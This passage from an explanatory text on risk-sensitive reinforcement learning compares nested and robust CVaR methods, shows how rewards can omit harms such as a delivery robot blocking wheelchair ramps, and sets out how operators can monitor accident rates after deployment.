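In the earlier example where Middle's real accident rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the formula at ρ = 100 shows that the chance of a return of −400 is at most 2.8 per cent. This bound is useful, but computing it requires knowing ε. Noorani and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-sensitive agent handled the changes in length better than the agent that ignored risk, which got much worse.

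*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) separates the two kinds of caution, using an inner risk measure for chance within each model and an outer one for uncertainty about which model is right. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it as data arrive. The paper compares this approach to that of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent, even in the worst half of the income distributions they consider possible.

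In one coin-toss problem, an agent sees how many of ten coins came up heads and may bet that the next total will be higher or lower. Each coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. An agent that maximises its average winnings declines to bet only after six heads. An agent that maximises a nested CVaR at 20 per cent bets only after seeing no more than one head or at least eight. Both agents know the true probabilities, so the second agent's extra caution comes entirely from aversion to chance.

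The inventory problem shows more clearly that aversion to chance and protection against a wrong model can lead to different actions. A shop that ignores risk restocks to eight units whenever it has two or fewer. With CVaR at 20 per cent, it still restocks to eight, but does so when it has five or fewer. A method that guards against a wrong model of demand also changes when the shop restocks, and it restocks to seven units instead of eight.

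Han and colleagues tested trained agents in changed conditions, with chances of heads from 0.3 to 0.9 and with demand shifted up or down. An outer CVaR gave lower worst-case costs than an outer average. Methods that optimise for the worst model in a fixed set helped mainly when the actual change matched the size of that set.

However, the outer measure reflects uncertainty about the training environment, and this uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. Han and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the true training model. An agent with millions of trips in a simulator would therefore be almost certain about the simulator, even if real streets are different. Han and colleagues suggest that stopping training early may improve robustness, which makes sense because it would leave the agent less certain.

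Zhang and colleagues address the difference between environments more directly. Their cautious agent learns in simulators before it adapts to a dangerous setting. They train several models on many environments that differ in some physical property, so the models' predictions differ from one another in an unfamiliar setting. The agent plans for the worse half of the predicted outcomes and becomes less cautious as experience narrows their range. In tests with a wider car, a longer pole, a disabled robot joint and larger balls, it had higher rewards and fewer catastrophic failures than the alternatives. The method works if the training environments vary in roughly the ways that matter in the new one.

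An agent protected against a wrong model can lose more money than an unprotected one when the model is good enough. Han and colleagues also tested agents that hedge stock-index options, using Chinese market prices from 2023 and 2024. In one test, the agent with an outer CVaR lost 401 and the one with an outer average lost 96. In the other, they lost 190 and 99. Each test covered only one year of prices, so the results do not show which agent would do better in a crash.

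### Harms that the reward leaves out

All these methods depend on the return measuring what matters. If a harm does not change the reward, two policies that differ only in that harm have the same distribution of returns. Any criterion based on that distribution therefore gives them the same score, and no value of ρ or α makes the agent avoid the harm.

Suppose the robot can save a little time by stopping on wheelchair ramps, which raises Middle's ordinary return from 90 to 91. Every criterion in the earlier tables then ranks blocking the ramps at least as high as leaving them clear. More caution can also increase an unrecorded harm. If the reward penalises collisions with cars but not frightening pedestrians, a very cautious robot may drive on the pavement to avoid cars.

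For example, Han and colleagues tested a hedging agent whose cost formula includes losses on shares and the payment to the option's buyer, but not trading fees. Under this formula, even an extremely risk-averse agent has no reason to trade less.

Designers can add a missing harm to the reward or give it a separate limit, but someone has to notice it first. A test should therefore record more than the return. Observers can list every event they would object to without knowing what the reward includes, and people who live along the robot's routes will notice things that its designers do not. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary trips also helps, because a harm outside the reward can occur on a trip with an excellent return.

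### What to watch after deployment

Even a thorough test covers few trips compared with years of use, so the operator has to keep monitoring accidents once the policy is in use. An operator who runs 1,000 Middle trips a week expects one accident a week. Four or more happen by chance in about one week a year, so four is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the accident rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the first week would almost certainly trigger one. If the rate only doubled, the chance would be 14 per cent each week, so the operator should also check longer periods. Over 10,000 trips, the chance of sixteen or more accidents is 5 per cent at the original rate and 84 per cent at twice that rate.

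Accidents reveal problems slowly, so the operator should also track near misses, complaints, ordinary returns, and how often staff overrule the robot. Comparing weather, routes and traffic with the test conditions can reveal a problem before any accident. If the test had ice on 1 per cent of trips and the fleet now meets it on 10 per cent, the test result no longer applies. The result also does not apply after a software update that changes the policy, or to an agent that keeps learning.

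A surprising result does not always mean that the risk parameter is wrong.

| Finding | What to reconsider first |
|---|---|
| The accident rate differs from the estimate | The model, then the policy that the same parameter selects |
| Accidents cost more than the reward assumes | The reward |
| People report a harm that the reward omits | The reward, or a separate limit on that harm |
| Staff often overrule the agent | The criterion, and the risk of the policy that is actually running |
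| The fleet, its finances or the people exposed change | T, δ and the risk parameter |

For example, if Middle's accident rate turns out to be 0.5 per cent, the boundary between Middle and Slow moves from ρ = 95 to about 163. This gives operators no reason to change ρ, but one who chose ρ = 120 should switch to Slow. One who chose ρ = 200 can keep Middle if 0.5 per cent is within the limit δ.

A long run without accidents is also evidence about the accident rate. After 10,000 trips without an accident, the upper limit on the rate is 0.03 per cent. The operator can use this figure to recalculate the policies' scores, but the run is not evidence about how much risk is acceptable, so it is no reason to accept a higher δ.
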